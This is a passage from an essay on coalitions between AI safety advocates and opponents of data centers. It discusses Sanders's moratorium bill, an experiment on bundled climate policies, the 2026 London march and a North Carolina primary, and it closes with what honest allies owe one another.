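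The February statement left out the conditions for ending the ban, perhaps because Sanders had not yet settled them. A Denver resident who agreed with him about water might have been surprised to learn in March that the ban would last until Congress had also dealt with job losses and shared out the wealth from AI. Allies who know one another's reasons can still disagree about when a ban should end, so an open coalition has to state its conditions as well as its reasons.

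### Whether one bill should carry so many causes

Purser objects mainly to combining the conditions, which she calls a "progressive policy grab bag". She argues that tackling safety, jobs and electricity prices in one unwieldy bill makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She would rather protect whistleblowers, expand unemployment insurance, use chip exports separately as a safety tool and fund a government institute that could require tests of frontier models. She writes that Congress should govern AI or protect communities from data centers if it wants to, but should not conflate the two "for expediency's sake".

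Whether a combination helps depends on how many votes each part adds and how many it drives away. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 35 want rules for frontier AI, 30 want to protect people from data centers, and 35 want neither. Each cause fails by itself if everyone else votes against it. If the first two groups support a joint bill, it passes with 65 votes. If adding a union labor requirement loses the bill 8 votes from the first group and 7 from the second, it gets 50 votes and fails by one. Purser's objection is strongest against conditions like this one, which neither main group needs.

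A reader of her article defended the bill as a way to introduce people to one another's worries. Someone worried about the environment or her job may listen to a warning about AI from a politician who takes that worry seriously. The reader compared this with the movement to build more housing, in which free-market libertarians campaign alongside socialists who detest them. The comparison is imperfect because a new block of flats gives the developer, the young renter and the socialist what they want, whereas a halt to construction can protect a farmer's well without giving the safety advocate any rules about AI models.

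Another critic thought Purser had misjudged the bill by treating the export ban as an afterthought. The critic wrote that the ban made the bill "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering." Purser agreed, and also accepted that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it were politically plausible. But she still didn't see why the United States should use its temporary lead in chips to press American labor and environmental priorities on other countries. The critic answered her claim that the bill would barely slow AI, but not this objection, because Congress could pass a chip ban that depended on safety rules alone.

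### An experiment on combined policies

The best evidence on combining causes comes from climate policy. For *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) surveyed 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019, when the Green New Deal was in the news. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between two randomly generated packages. One package might combine a carbon tax with a $15 minimum wage and Democratic sponsors, and the other a different carbon tax with free college and sponsors from both parties. Each person made three such choices in the main experiment, for a total of 14,856 packages. Because the contents were random, the researchers could estimate how much any one policy changed a package's chance of being chosen.

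Most additions made a package more popular. A job guarantee raised its chance of support by 12 percentage points, affordable housing by 11, unionised clean-energy jobs by 10 and a $15 minimum wage by 9. Government health insurance and free college also raised support overall, but they attracted Democrats and put off Republicans, so an addition can make a package both more popular and more partisan. Affordable housing and the minimum wage had no clear effect on Republicans. Cost had the largest effect, with packages that raised a household's energy costs by $55 a month doing 21 points worse than ones that raised them by $10.

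These results give some support to Sanders's conditions on union jobs and electricity bills, but they are a poor guide to the bill as a whole. Participants had to choose one package from each pair, so a 12-point gain doesn't mean that 12 percent more Americans would back a climate law with a job guarantee. They saw no attack advertisements, and they were members of the public, while Purser is worried about Congress. Most importantly, the social and economic policies that the researchers added offered people benefits, such as a higher wage or a cheaper home. Nobody tested what happens when a campaign about electricity bills adds a warning that AI might kill everyone.

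Sanders's warning about existential risk may put some people off. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that it was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He explained that many in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation and workplace surveillance. Other people on the left think technology companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving, and may see talk of extinction as more exaggeration. Merchant did not measure how common the reaction he described is. At least one union was willing to work with safety advocates, since the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024.

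### The London march

The alliance behind the march past AI companies' London offices on 28 February 2026 was open about its partners' different aims. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms of existing AI products, and others. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) listed each partner's aim separately. PauseAI UK wanted a global pause on frontier research, Pull the Plug wanted to halt present harms and put AI under democratic oversight, and a third group, Assemble, wanted citizens' assemblies.

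The partners united behind one narrow demand. PauseAI and Pull the Plug's invitation, *March Against the Machines*, asked the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", meaning that the company would stop if all the others did and independent auditors verified it. Someone worried about artists' work could support this demand as easily as someone worried about extinction. This is close to Sunstein's model, except that the partners also published their deeper reasons.

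The speeches were less unified. Transformer reports that one speaker, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers talked about data centers and water. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and the mood generically left-wing. He believed that groups with deep disagreements should be able to ally on common interests, but didn't feel that the other side had cooperated with him. He complained that he had added to the crowd for a message he didn't support, though nobody had deceived him about who was coming.

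The size of a joint crowd is also hard to interpret. Transformer estimated 300 people at the march's peak, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands". PauseAI UK called the event a great success in coalition building and said the two main groups had turned out in equal numbers. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* pointed out that, if so, only about 150 marchers came through the group that wants a pause. A politician who saw the crowd would know that people were unhappy about AI, but not how many of them wanted companies to stop training frontier models. PauseAI UK thinks its name protects it from this confusion because the name includes its demand.

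An American alliance achieved more with even less in common. Woolf describes how some Republicans sided with Sanders and union leaders to help defeat the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. These allies had to agree on only one vote. Once they had won it, a conservative state could protect children and a liberal one could regulate employers without consulting each other. Sanders's bill requires much more of its supporters, who would have to agree on eight conditions and stay together until Congress met them.

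### Rival candidates in North Carolina

Safety advocates and opponents of data centers can also back opposing candidates. In March 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee faced a Democratic primary challenge in North Carolina's fourth district from Nida Allam, a county commissioner. Sanders endorsed Allam, who supported his national moratorium. Jobs and Democracy, a political committee supported by Anthropic, belongs to the network around Public First, Brad Carson's AI safeguards group. It spent over $1.3 million to help Foushee, according to The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026), or about $1.6 million, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

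The candidates differed less on the local dispute than this suggests. Allam campaigned against a developer's plan to build a large data center near the town of Apex. Foushee said she didn't support it either, but that local leaders should decide. She also promised to regulate AI. The money became an issue too. The American Prospect (2026) reported that hundreds of residents had signed a letter asking the candidates to oppose the data center and reject the industry's money. Allam ran an advertisement linking Foushee's backers to the American attack on Iran, in which the military had reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude.

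Foushee won by 49.18 percent to 48.22 percent, according to the unofficial count in Carolina Journal's *Foushee narrowly wins NC-4 Democratic primary as progressive challenger Allam concedes*. In a race that close, the committee's spending may have decided the result, but so might many other things. Allam had outside help too, including nearly $1 million from a group that opposes pro-Israel spending in elections. She said the AI lobby had "bought" the seat.

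A safety advocate might see the committee's money as support for a candidate who would regulate AI, while a resident of Apex might see a frontier developer paying to defeat the candidate who most wanted to stop data centers. Both would be right, and disclosure doesn't resolve the conflict. The problem could recur, since committees linked to Public First had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders has urged Democrats to refuse money from such groups.

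### What honest allies owe each other

Before residents share their money or bargaining position with an advocate who joins their campaign, she should tell them what she wants and what would make her stop. This follows from the difference between allies and Sunstein's judges. She doesn't need to talk about extinction at every meeting, but anyone who depends on her should be able to predict when she will leave and when she will refuse to settle.

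Partners should sign only claims they believe. If they disagree about the wells, the coalition can publish a joint demand, a reason all members accept, and a separate list of each group's own reasons, much as PauseAI did in London. For example, everyone might agree that the county should not approve a data center until it knows how much water the site will need.

Each group should also be able to recognise its own cause in the campaign. The London organisers might have avoided Hazelden's complaint by agreeing beforehand how much time each concern would get and asking every speaker to return to the shared demand. The North Carolina primary suggests that groups should also say what their alliance doesn't cover. If a safety group expects to fund the opponent of the residents' favourite candidate, it should tell the residents before the advertisements appear.

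Coalitions face their hardest problems when one side gets what it wants first. Suppose a farmer in Newton County sues to stop a data center. A safety advocate has told him her own reasons for supporting the case and has promised to pay $80,000 of the $100,000 in legal costs. Halfway through the case, the company offers to build a reservoir that would secure his water supply.

He is free to accept. She can ask him to warn her before he signs, so she can look for another plaintiff. She can also ask him to describe the deal truthfully and not to call the data center harmless if he doesn't think it is. If he promised at the start to write to his senator in favor of testing frontier models, she can remind him of that. But she can't ask him to turn down the reservoir. His settlement may end the case, and she accepted that risk when she paid for someone else's lawsuit.

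Suppose that Congress acts first and lets a regulator block dangerous models. The advocate no longer cares whether this data center opens. The farmer can still ask her for the rest of the $80,000, because he would not have sued without her money and may have angered neighbors who wanted the tax revenue, but he can't ask her to pay for his next lawsuit. She can't promise a company that the residents will drop their case if the company stops fighting the new law.

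She has a stronger duty to stay than he does, because he may lose both the case and his water if she leaves early, while she would lose only money she knew she might lose if he did. A sponsor who isn't sure she will still care in two years should promise a smaller sum or pay it all at the start.

Sanders's bill would stop data center construction immediately, giving residents who oppose data centers what they want. Safety advocates would have to wait for Congress to write a law on AI products, and by then many residents might have lost interest in helping them. A town that wanted a data center would also have to wait until Congress dealt with jobs and dangerous models, even if the project met every local condition.

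Congress could avoid this by letting construction resume wherever a data center met the local conditions, and regulating AI models in a separate law. That would be fairer to the town, but safety advocates would lose their leverage, since companies could build again without accepting any limits on their models. Advocates who want to keep the conditions together to preserve that leverage can do so honestly if they tell the town that this is why it is waiting.
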